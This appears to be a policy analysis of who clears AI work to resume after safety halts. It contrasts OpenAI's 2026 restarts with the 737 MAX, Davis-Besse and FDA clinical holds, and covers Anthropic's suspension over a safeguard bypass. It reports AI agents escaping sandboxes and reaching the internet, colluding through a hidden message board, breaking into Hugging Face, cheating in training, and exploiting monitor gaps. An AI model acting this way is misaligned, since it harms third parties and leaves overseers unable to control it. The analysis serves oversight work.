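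A replay is a sensible test because it checks the repair against the original problem. But OpenAI did not say how many situations it replayed or what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught. It also acknowledged in a footnote that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, partly because of chance and partly because the simulated environment is imperfect.

The severity judgement deserves more attention than it got. In one of the supposedly minor misses, the model tried without good reason to access computing resources that belonged to other employees. The attempt failed, but those employees might have graded it differently. The post doesn't identify the grader, who had a large part in clearing the restart.

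Still, thin evidence is easier to accept when a restart is small and easy to reverse. In this case, a few people regained access to the model under closer monitoring, and OpenAI could withdraw it again the same day.

### A restart before anyone knew the cause

On July 4, AI agents overloaded an internal OpenAI service that supplies software packages, and it went down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its security team blocked a route the agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents try to exploit weaknesses in software.

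By July 8 the agents had regained internet access and rebuilt a message board they had been using to exchange information without permission. On July 11 and 12 they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not notice unusual activity until July 19, at least eleven days after the restart.

OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and put the agents back on the same tasks. This repair resembles the one in the invented case, where a colleague cancels a password and nobody finds out why the agents wanted it. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. A reviewer who had asked why the agents were communicating might have found this before the restart.

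In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board, along with some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that the board existed or understand what the communication meant. A service crash had stopped the work, so nobody had ordered a halt and could explain it to them. No rule seems to have required anyone to look for the people elsewhere in the company who had the relevant knowledge.

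From the outside, this outage looked like an ordinary fault with a security problem attached, and the team treated it as one. It would be unfair to expect a company to pause its research for weeks whenever a package service fails, so somebody has to decide early whether a stoppage is a technical fault or a safety halt. An outage should count as a safety halt if agents caused it by doing something they weren't supposed to.

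### The return after Hugging Face

On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. It then expanded its halt, pausing the use of its most advanced models on its research computers for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It later cleared the paused jobs one at a time.

OpenAI's August 18 post required stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code, and a network arranged so that a break-in at one service doesn't by itself open a path to the internet. OpenAI also began testing these boundaries continuously with simulated attacks. The strictest rules applied to work involving Astra and to all cyber-related work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first, which was a good order because it let the people most likely to find further problems resume work before everyone else.

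OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, tested them by attacking them, extended its monitoring, and moved staff onto security, safety and alignment. It has not given the exact dates.

OpenAI didn't bring back the research model mainly responsible for the break-in. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. Because it retired the model, OpenAI didn't have to show that it had trained the behaviour out.

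Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, had also reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data. OpenAI later built a test from the incident that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without the safeguards that surround it in production, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs. When OpenAI resumed research with models like Sol, it knew about this tendency and relied on enclosures and monitors to contain it.

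Clearing each job separately let OpenAI restart harmless work early and learn from it before approving anything more dangerous. It also required many small decisions. Many of these were probably made by people close to each job, who had the strongest interest in resuming it.

### The largest training run

OpenAI set its most demanding condition for its largest planned RL run, meant for future versions of Astra. On August 18 the run was on hold while the company did smaller-scale training and tests to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI repeated this on August 26 and restarted the run on August 28.

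OpenAI disclosed the restart four days later, in its September 1 post, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. This is narrower than the earlier condition, because a company can meet a security requirement without learning anything new about how its model behaves. The evidence about behaviour may have arrived in the two days between August 26 and the restart. More likely, OpenAI already had most of it by August 26 and reused an older sentence.

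The September 1 post contains some evidence that Astra is aligned. In the test where Sol targeted the security systems in 56% of runs, Astra never did. However, OpenAI built the test around one known incident, and a model may behave better on a test than elsewhere.

The evidence also describes Astra as it stood in August, but an RL run changes the model. OpenAI's investigation found that unauthorized communication between agents and complicated forms of cheating had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the Hugging Face model. A model can therefore pass every test at the start of a run and become dangerous halfway through. An approver could address this by clearing the run only up to a certain point and requiring new evidence there. OpenAI's post describes continuous monitoring, which serves part of the same purpose, but doesn't mention any such points for this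 run.

Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold after the largest runs had restarted. An experimental run can easily be more dangerous than a large run in a well-guarded environment.

Three outside researchers published their findings about the break-in two days before the restart. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If this expectation is right, OpenAI's August 18 condition was better, and its September 1 explanation left out the most important part.

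### The September pause

The next escape came about three weeks later, but press reports disagree about the date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's incident report at length, gives September 20. By OpenAI's own count, reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, work resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on September 20, so NDTV's date is probably missing a digit. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

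During an OpenAI training run, an agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web without access to the live internet. The agent found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to another company's chatbot. In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

The monitoring raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether it should stop. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

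OpenAI later extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing other incidents, in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. If so, the 11-day halt applied to the first run that stopped, and most of the other work stopped for about six days. That work had apparently continued for up to five days after OpenAI learned that one of its safety assumptions was false.

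Before restarting, OpenAI promised to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do additional red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. Read strictly, the second condition requires only that the tests take place, whatever they find, but OpenAI did much more. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded in several ways, including by reaching the live internet. The company patched the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and cut frontier training off from the internet.

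The Tribune reports that OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. A difficult route may therefore remain, as may an easy one that the monitors would detect. The second possibility is worrying because in September the run continued for hours after the monitors detected a problem. The improved shutdown system was therefore at least as important to this restart as the patches.

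OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model that had got out, even though the scoring had correctly penalized the behaviour. This suggests that the company didn't trust correct scoring to remove the behaviour. A manager who wants to restart from the latest saved copy should have to address the same doubt.

### Who approved the restarts

| What stopped | How long | Condition for restart, or work done before it | Named approver | Outside check before restart |
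|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-horizon model | Unstated; access returned several weeks before July 20 | New safeguards and a replay of earlier failures | None | None mentioned |
| Cybersecurity evaluations in July | At most four days | Rebuilt service, removal of exposed credentials | None | None mentioned |
| Research runs with code execution or internet tools | Varied by job; many Astra jobs still waiting on August 18 | Stronger isolation and monitoring | None | Outsiders studied the incident; no check of the restart mentioned |
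| RL training of models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments, attack tests, wider monitoring | None | Outsiders studied the incident; no check of the restart mentioned |
| Largest RL run | Until August 28; start of hold unstated | New safety and security requirements, more evidence of alignment | None | Outside report on the July incident, not on the new safeguards |
| Frontier training, evaluation and tool use in September | 11 days by OpenAI's count | Confirmation that the gap was closed, further red-teaming | None reported | None reported |

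In these accounts, OpenAI usually writes "we" instead of naming who approved a restart. Under its written rules, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on severe risks, so one of them presumably cleared the largest run. It is harder to guess who cleared the individual research jobs.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw OpenAI's review of the break-in, a spokesperson said in July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). That doesn't show that the committee approved the August 28 restart. The directors may have discussed the restart in advance, and may even have insisted on some of its conditions, but OpenAI's posts of August 26 and September 1 don't mention the committee.

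On August 26, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". It had already been clearing jobs to restart for about a month, and it restarted the largest run two days after the promise. The confusion in September shows that at least the rules on stopping a run were still too unclear to work in practice.

A company has decent reasons not to publish the approver's name, since that person might face harassment or lobbying from colleagues, and several people may have shared the decision. But OpenAI could name the position without naming its holder. Staff would then know where to send contrary evidence, and the board would know whom to question afterwards. When NASA's Administrator overruled two of his senior advisers in 2006, reporters could ask him why. OpenAI attributes its decision only to "we", so people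 outside the company don't know whom to ask.

Outsiders also learned about these restarts too late to object. OpenAI described the long-horizon model's return only after the model had been back in use for several weeks. The October restart stayed undisclosed for 22 days. OpenAI can reasonably keep a weakness secret until it is fixed, but announcing the date and conditions of a restart would help an attacker very little.

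OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping expensive work voluntarily, telling the public why and usually listing what it had to fix. Stricter requirements for restarting could make companies halt less often, or call their halts maintenance. Requiring another person's agreement only after an escape or unexplained behaviour would reduce that risk, and would still have covered the three largest halts in the table.

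### What METR and Redwood checked

METR and Redwood Research did two separate pieces of work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but neither assessed whether OpenAI was ready to restart.

For METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They examined what the agents did between June 26 and July 13. A good account of the causes helps an approver judge a repair, but the researchers set out to explain the incident, and the period they examined ended before OpenAI built most of its new safeguards.

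The other exercise came closer. From July 21 to August 11, each organization placed one researcher inside OpenAI to test an arrangement for longer-term access to its code, documents and technical staff. The researchers examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The two organizations published a summary on October 22, three weeks after frontier training restarted. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a full 61-page version and had the right to redact sensitive information from the public one.

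Monitoring was one of the main safeguards behind OpenAI's August restarts, so these findings bear directly on them. But the findings describe the monitoring system as of July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review, so some of the weaknesses may have been fixed before the largest run restarted. It is also unclear when OpenAI received the long report, and the person who cleared that run may not have been able to read it first.

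The Straits Times reported that the two organizations had still not verified OpenAI's fixes when the summary came out. OpenAI's assurance that it had made the fixes covered only its production safeguards, and the July agents escaped from an internal evaluation that ran without those safeguards. The assurance leaves unclear whether OpenAI had also repaired every weakness that affected only its research systems.

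A retest would probably have been quick, since the people who found the weaknesses already knew how to look for them. OpenAI could have required them to confirm the fixes before it restarted. Outside evaluators are scarce, and companies worry that they might leak secrets to competitors, but OpenAI had already let these two in and shown them the code.

### When the user decides

Most halts of an AI system are far smaller than a pause in training. A monitor stops one agent during a task, and somebody decides whether it may continue. OpenAI handles these halts quite differently depending on whether the agent is in a training run or working for a user.

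During training, small detectors continuously monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity.

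An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detects a problem, even if everyone meets the targets. That would have been fast enough in July, since OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The response to the September alert took five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows, though it is unclear whether the rule applied. Apparently staff had expected the software to stop the run, and when it didn't, they were less sure that they should. A duty officer needs to know that the run must stop even if the automatic shutdown has failed.

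The safety and security teams that receive these alerts don't depend on the run, but the research team also takes part. The published rule doesn't cover disagreements between the teams.

When the monitor pauses a session with the long-horizon model, by contrast, only the user decides whether it continues. OpenAI planned something similar for Astra's customers. It may ask users of ChatGPT or Codex, its programming tool, to review a flagged action before the model continues. If another company's software calls the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops. That is a sensible default, because there may be nobody watching to review the action.

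The user is often the right person to ask whether work should resume. A monitor may flag a model for deleting 300 files when only the user knows he asked it to empty that folder. False alarms are also common enough to matter. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its session monitor conservative and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less. If every alarm went to a safety team, users would wait hours for permission to finish ordinary work, and many would look for a way to turn the monitor off.

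The user wants his task finished, and after several false alarms he will probably approve the next restart without reading much. Even if he reads carefully, he may miss the problem. OpenAI built the session monitor because a long series of steps that each look harmless can lead to an unacceptable result. If the user is shown only the last step, he won't see the pattern that triggered the halt.

The harm may also fall on someone other than the user. When the long-horizon model tried to access other employees' computing resources, its user would have lost nothing if it had succeeded, and he might have got his answer sooner.

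The Hugging Face agents are an extreme example of clearance by an interested party. One agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's servers but held off, noting in its reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and went ahead. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. Even a human user, who has authority over his own task, has none over another company's servers.

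OpenAI's session monitor looks for attempts to bypass either a restriction set by the user or a safety boundary, and who clears the model to resume could depend on which it tried to bypass. A user who told the model not to touch a folder can change his mind and let it continue, but if the model tried to get round a boundary that protects other people, someone with no stake in the task should decide. By the same test, the manager of the invented run couldn't excuse his agents for opening files on the scoring server, because the company relies on that server to learn what its model can do.

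## Regulators that must clear a restart: aircraft, reactors and drug trials

OpenAI approved its own restarts in 2026. In some older industries, a company that a regulator has stopped needs the regulator's permission to start again, even if it has fixed the problem and is losing money. US and European agencies have published documents showing how this worked for an aircraft and a reactor, and how it works for drug trials.

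### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading from the single sensor it used to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing had added MCAS to make the controls feel suitably heavy when that angle was steep. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could repeat it five seconds later.

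After the first 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft keep flying and ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure. Three days after the second crash, it grounded the aircraft in the United States. It acted under a statute that lets its Administrator issue orders that take effect immediately in an air safety emergency, according to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020).

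The FAA's account of the review (2020) lists seven problems that Boeing had to address. Three concerned MCAS. The new software compares two sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once per event, and never so far that the pilots can't counter it with the control column. Three more concerned a warning message that didn't work on some aircraft, crew procedures and training, and sensor repair. The seventh was a very unlikely computer fault that had not caused either crash but would have required the pilots to react quickly.

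Boeing designed the changes and did most of the testing. The FAA normally lets a manufacturer's staff make many of the findings that a design meets the rules, but it made all the findings on the MCAS changes itself. More than 40 people worked on the review full time. A separate advisory board examined the changes. Its members came from NASA, the Air Force, a federal transport research centre and the FAA, and none had helped certify the original aircraft, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

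The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ran its own review instead of adopting the FAA's conclusions. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes simulator sessions that confirmed that the old procedure for unreliable airspeed readings gave pilots too much to do at once. The revised procedure lets them switch off a distracting stall warning. EASA also barred the aircraft from certain high-precision approaches because Boeing had not adequately tested how sensor failures would affect them. It published its conditions for return in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA's decision.

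FAA Administrator Steve Dickson signed the order lifting the US grounding on November 18, 2020. Existing US aircraft still could not fly until a new FAA directive took effect and their operators had made the repairs it required. These included installing the software and separating some wires that ran too close together. Each aircraft then needed a sensor test and an operational readiness flight, as the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* explains. Pilots had to complete new training, which the FAA had to approve for each airline.

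Boeing had also built about 450 aircraft that it could not deliver, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020). FAA staff had to inspect each new aircraft in person before the agency certified it. Law360's *Aviation Watch* (2021) reported that American Airlines began flying the 737 MAX between New York and Miami on December 29. The FAA therefore cleared the design first and left separate conditions in place for the aircraft, the airlines and the pilots.

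### The Davis-Besse reactor

On February 16, 2002, FirstEnergy shut down its Davis-Besse reactor near Toledo, Ohio, for routine refuelling. While inspecting the reactor vessel's lid, workers discovered that boric acid had eaten a cavity into the steel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, sent inspectors. On March 13 it issued a letter listing six commitments that FirstEnergy had to fulfil before restarting. These included preserving the damaged parts, finding the cause, checking for similar corrosion elsewhere and obtaining approval for its repair plan.

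In April the NRC created a special oversight panel from its own staff. NRC records list eight members, including the senior resident inspector, who worked at the plant. The panel issued a restart checklist in August and updated it three times as it learned more. Its inspections covered the lid as well as emergency cooling, radiation protection, the engineering backlog and the company's management.

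FirstEnergy itself had to explain what had gone wrong, and the NRC checked its explanation. The company also examined why its quality assurance staff and managers had missed the corrosion. At first, its search for similar damage lacked proper criteria for what was acceptable, and the people doing it were inadequately trained. NRC inspectors reported these problems, FirstEnergy corrected them, and the inspectors came back to check. The NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) documents this process in detail.

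The NRC never obtained a definitive technical account of how the cavity had formed. It accepted FirstEnergy's explanation as plausible, partly because of earlier cases of boric acid corrosion, and judged this sufficient for the company to install a replacement lid from a cancelled plant in Michigan. An approver can tolerate more uncertainty about the cause when the operator removes the damaged part, as OpenAI did when it retired the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

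FirstEnergy asked for permission to restart on November 23, 2003. As repairs neared completion, the panel had asked NRC staff for any concerns about a restart and added them to the list of matters to resolve. The panel's chairman recommended approval on February 26 in Grobe (2004), *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*. The panel had no power to approve the restart. James Caldwell, the NRC's regional administrator, approved it on March 8, after senior headquarters officials agreed.

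In *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor* (2004), the advocacy group Public Citizen had urged the NRC to refuse the restart and take away the reactor's licence. Federal investigators were still looking into possible wrongdoing, but the NRC reviewed their results and decided that it didn't need to take immediate enforcement action.

As a condition of its approval, the NRC ordered FirstEnergy to obtain independent assessments of its operations, engineering, corrective actions and safety culture every year for five years. The panel stayed in place, an additional resident inspector worked at the plant, and NRC staff monitored the restart continuously. These measures let the NRC test whether improvements made during the shutdown would last under the pressure of operating the reactor.

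### The clinical hold

Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it must send an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the trial may begin. The FDA can also stop a trial with an order called a clinical hold, and the trial then can't resume until the FDA gives permission.

Under 21 CFR 312.42, the FDA may impose a clinical hold if a trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risk. The company must then stop enrolling new patients. It should also take existing patients off the drug, unless the FDA specifically lets them continue for their own safety. A hold can be complete or partial. The FDA can order it by telephone, but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days.

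To get the hold lifted, the company, known as the sponsor, submits a written request and a complete response to the problems the FDA identified. The FDA must reply in writing within 30 calendar days, either lifting or keeping the hold, and must give reasons. The director of the division that reviews the drug usually decides. If the FDA misses the deadline, the trial still can't resume until the agency notifies the sponsor that the hold is over.

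The FDA had no deadline for replying until Congress required one in 1997. When the agency added the deadline to its rule, it also removed a provision that had let sponsors end certain holds themselves once they had corrected the problem. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) explains that problems a sponsor can fix without permission don't need a hold, and that the agency usually settles them by discussion.

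A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. It can meet the responsible officials, bring its own experts and suggest that the agency consult outside ones. The FDA may refer major scientific disputes to an advisory committee. None of these steps allows the trial to resume in the meantime.

Under a similar rule, the manager in the invented case could submit his repair at ten o'clock but could not restart. He would have to answer only what the official asked, so the wording of the hold would matter a good deal.

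### Who did the work, and who waited

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Davis-Besse | Clinical hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assembled the evidence | Mostly Boeing | Mostly FirstEnergy | The drug's sponsor |
| Who checked it | FAA, an advisory board, and other countries' regulators | NRC inspectors and the oversight panel | The FDA's reviewing division |
| How long it took | 20 months from grounding to the US order lifting it | Just over two years from shutdown to approval | Varies; the FDA has 30 days to answer a complete response |
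| If the regulator was slow | Aircraft stayed grounded | Reactor stayed shut | Trial stays stopped, even after the deadline |

These figures overstate how long the companies spent waiting for approval. Boeing submitted its final design documents on October 16, 2020, and the FAA approved the design a month later. The NRC took three and a half months to decide after FirstEnergy asked to restart, and the company was still updating its report during that time. Much of the remaining time went to finding faults, making repairs and testing them. The regulators lengthened this work by asking for more, but some of their requests concerned real faults, so it is hard to call the added time a waste.

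### Why an outsider should have to agree

Passengers, people living near a reactor and patients in a trial bear much of the danger of a bad restart, but they can't inspect the repair and have no vote in the company. Even an independent director works for an organization that loses money while the halt lasts, whereas a regulator doesn't lose that money and the company can't dismiss it for refusing. These are the basic reasons to require a regulator's agreement, and they are strongest when an accident would mostly harm people outside the company.

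A regulator can also widen the inquiry. Boeing first focused on when MCAS would activate and reset. As testing continued, the FAA began examining the larger system that contained MCAS, and the final changes also covered a computer fault that had played no part in the crashes. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy needed a sound lid to run the reactor again, but the NRC also wanted to know why the company's managers had overlooked the damage to the old one.

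These accounts come from the regulators, which have an interest in showing that their reviews were useful, and the companies might have found some of the faults anyway. EASA's review is a better test of whether a regulator's review is useful, because EASA worked from the same Boeing data as the FAA and still imposed limits of its own. It also simulated failures, and its results sometimes differed from those in Boeing's documents. None of the differences revealed an unsafe condition, but nobody could have known that before the tests.

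The 737 MAX also shows that even a strict restart rule helps only after someone orders a halt, and that a regulator can misjudge that decision just as a company can. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft after the Lion Air crash but chose a revised procedure instead, and the second crash came a little over four months later.

### Reliance on the company's data

The FAA ran about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests on the revised 737 MAX and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. The foreign authorities reviewed the same Boeing data, so several regulators could have repeated any mistake in it. During the pandemic, EASA's pilots had limited access to Boeing's engineering simulator, and EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests to assess one failure.

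EASA concluded that, during the aircraft's original certification, nobody had adequately told it that MCAS was new or critical. It had therefore concentrated on features that Boeing and the FAA had highlighted, such as the engines and cockpit displays. EASA also found that weaknesses in Boeing's safety assessments had kept the company from identifying the risk of relying on one sensor. A company that doesn't know which part of its product is dangerous can therefore mislead a regulator without hiding anything.

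Regulators can't repeat all of a company's work, but they can check some of it and make the rest harder to distort. The NRC made FirstEnergy keep the damaged lid until specimens had reached a laboratory, and inspected whether the company's information was complete and accurate. FDA's draft *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2002) explained that the agency may consider a hold when an investigator submits false information. For offshore energy leases, eCFR's *When may BSEE order a suspension?* (2023) lets the regulator require a study of the harm, at the company's expense, before work resumes. The regulator then publishes the results so that others can look for mistakes.

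A regulator can learn more from a few well-chosen tests than from thousands of hours of reading, especially if it chooses the tests after seeing what the company expects to happen. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to preserve the logs and the halted model and let an outsider choose which failures to reproduce.

### Capture

Regulators sometimes come to share the interests of the companies they regulate, which economists and political scientists call capture. They rely on the industry's experts, meet the same people for years and may want jobs from them later. The FAA had another reason to be lenient in 2020, because it had certified the original aircraft and so was partly examining its own mistake.

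Several investigations had faulted Boeing and its regulators and pointed to lax oversight during the first certification, according to Laris, Aratani and Duncan (2020), *FAA lifts ban on Boeing 737 Max after deadly crashes*. EASA found that some of the aircraft's wiring broke existing rules on separation, a fault it thought the original certification should have eliminated. EASA had accepted that certification too. This is evidence of poor oversight, which can result from capture but also from overwork or misplaced trust.

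The FAA tried to address the suspicion by bringing in experts who had not worked on the first certification and inviting public comments on the repairs. Administrator Dickson took the new pilot training and flew the aircraft for two hours. Flying's *FAA Approves 737 Max Service* (2020) reported that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader still criticized the review and alleged that the agency was too close to Boeing. Dickson's flight was probably better at reassuring passengers than at finding rare computer faults. The outside experts and the separate European review were more useful because they could disagree with the FAA on technical grounds.

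Regulatory capture is a good reason to distrust a single regulator, but it does little to justify letting the company clear itself, since the company has the same interest in restarting and usually a stronger one. The danger of capture is that the regulator's approval will make everyone else less careful. The NRC's poll of its staff is a protection that takes little effort, because it lets an inspector who disagrees with senior officials raise the problem before they decide.

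### Delay and expertise

A slow regulator can do harm. Boeing couldn't deliver finished aircraft, and a patient whose trial stops may lose a drug that was helping. The FDA's power to let existing patients continue treatment is a sensible exception, because it lets the agency consider the danger of stopping treatment separately from the danger of continuing it.

The FDA's 30-day rule puts pressure on the agency to respond, but a missed deadline doesn't allow the trial to resume. The rule is imperfect because the clock starts only when the sponsor's response is complete, and the agency and the sponsor may disagree about whether it is. Letting a halt lapse whenever the regulator missed a deadline would be worse, since the most dangerous restarts could go through simply because they took longest to review.

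Regulators also know less about a company's product than its engineers do, but they don't need to know as much, because they are judging a particular repair and can make the company explain it. Even so, the FAA needed more than 60,000 staff hours and help from other agencies to judge the 737 MAX. A government office with a few generalists could not have done this. It would probably have approved whatever it couldn't understand or refused everything, and either result would discredit outside clearance.

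### What made clearance workable

The FAA, NRC and FDA had legal power to keep the work stopped. The FAA could issue an emergency order, the NRC could change the conditions of a reactor's licence, and a federal statute confirmed the FDA's authority to impose holds. Because these powers existed in advance, the companies argued mainly about the evidence. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 was less clear. Perez notes that the government did not publish it or state its legal basis.

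The NRC also had people on site before anything went wrong. A resident inspector can walk through the plant, talk to its workers, and notice when the company's reports don't match what is happening. The FAA's inspections of new aircraft served some of the same purpose, though the inspectors arrived much later. Inspectors who are always on site are more exposed to capture by the company, so it helped that the resident inspector was only one of the panel's eight members and that more senior officials made the decision.

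Technical standards made refusals easier to justify. The FAA could require Boeing to separate the wires because they broke a written rule, without proving that they would cause a crash. The NRC could check the replacement lid against the engineering code for pressure vessels. The FDA can put a trial on hold just because it lacks the information to assess the risk, and the sponsor then has to supply it. Without such a standard, the regulator has to show that the product is dangerous, over the objections of people who know it better.

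Companies also need a way to challenge a regulator that is wrong. The FDA's procedure is the clearest of the three, because it requires written reasons and gives the sponsor several ways to dispute them while the hold continues. These appeals also protect the regulator, because a company that can present its evidence to a more senior scientist has less excuse to complain to a politician.

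## Outside clearance of AI work: governments, evaluators and the law

No US agency has the kind of standing power over AI models that the FDA has over drug trials. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the company could not fully restore them until the Commerce Secretary agreed.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, ran behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful work such as breaking into computers. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems.

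Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on June 12 requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the order covered internal use as well as release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

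Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a flaw like this would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute with a fair and transparent process.

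Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It had obvious reasons to play down the flaw, but anyone with the Amazon report could check the claim by repeating the test. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 security researchers also objected that the ban was hampering defensive work.

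Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the order in the unpublished letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), although Perez describes the legal basis as unstated. One ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching foreign military intelligence. Officials feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

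Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to rule.

### Who agreed to the return

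Lutnick lifted the halt in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick wrote that he had found the safeguards appropriate, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

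Lutnick therefore approved both steps, under the same export powers he had used to impose the halt. Apparently no other department had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that letters like the June 12 one don't need the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give on licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

The technical case for the return rested on a new classifier, which Anthropic reported blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they did agree, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified keeping Fable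 5 off the market for 18 days.

Lutnick also relied on promises from Anthropic. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for these and future models.

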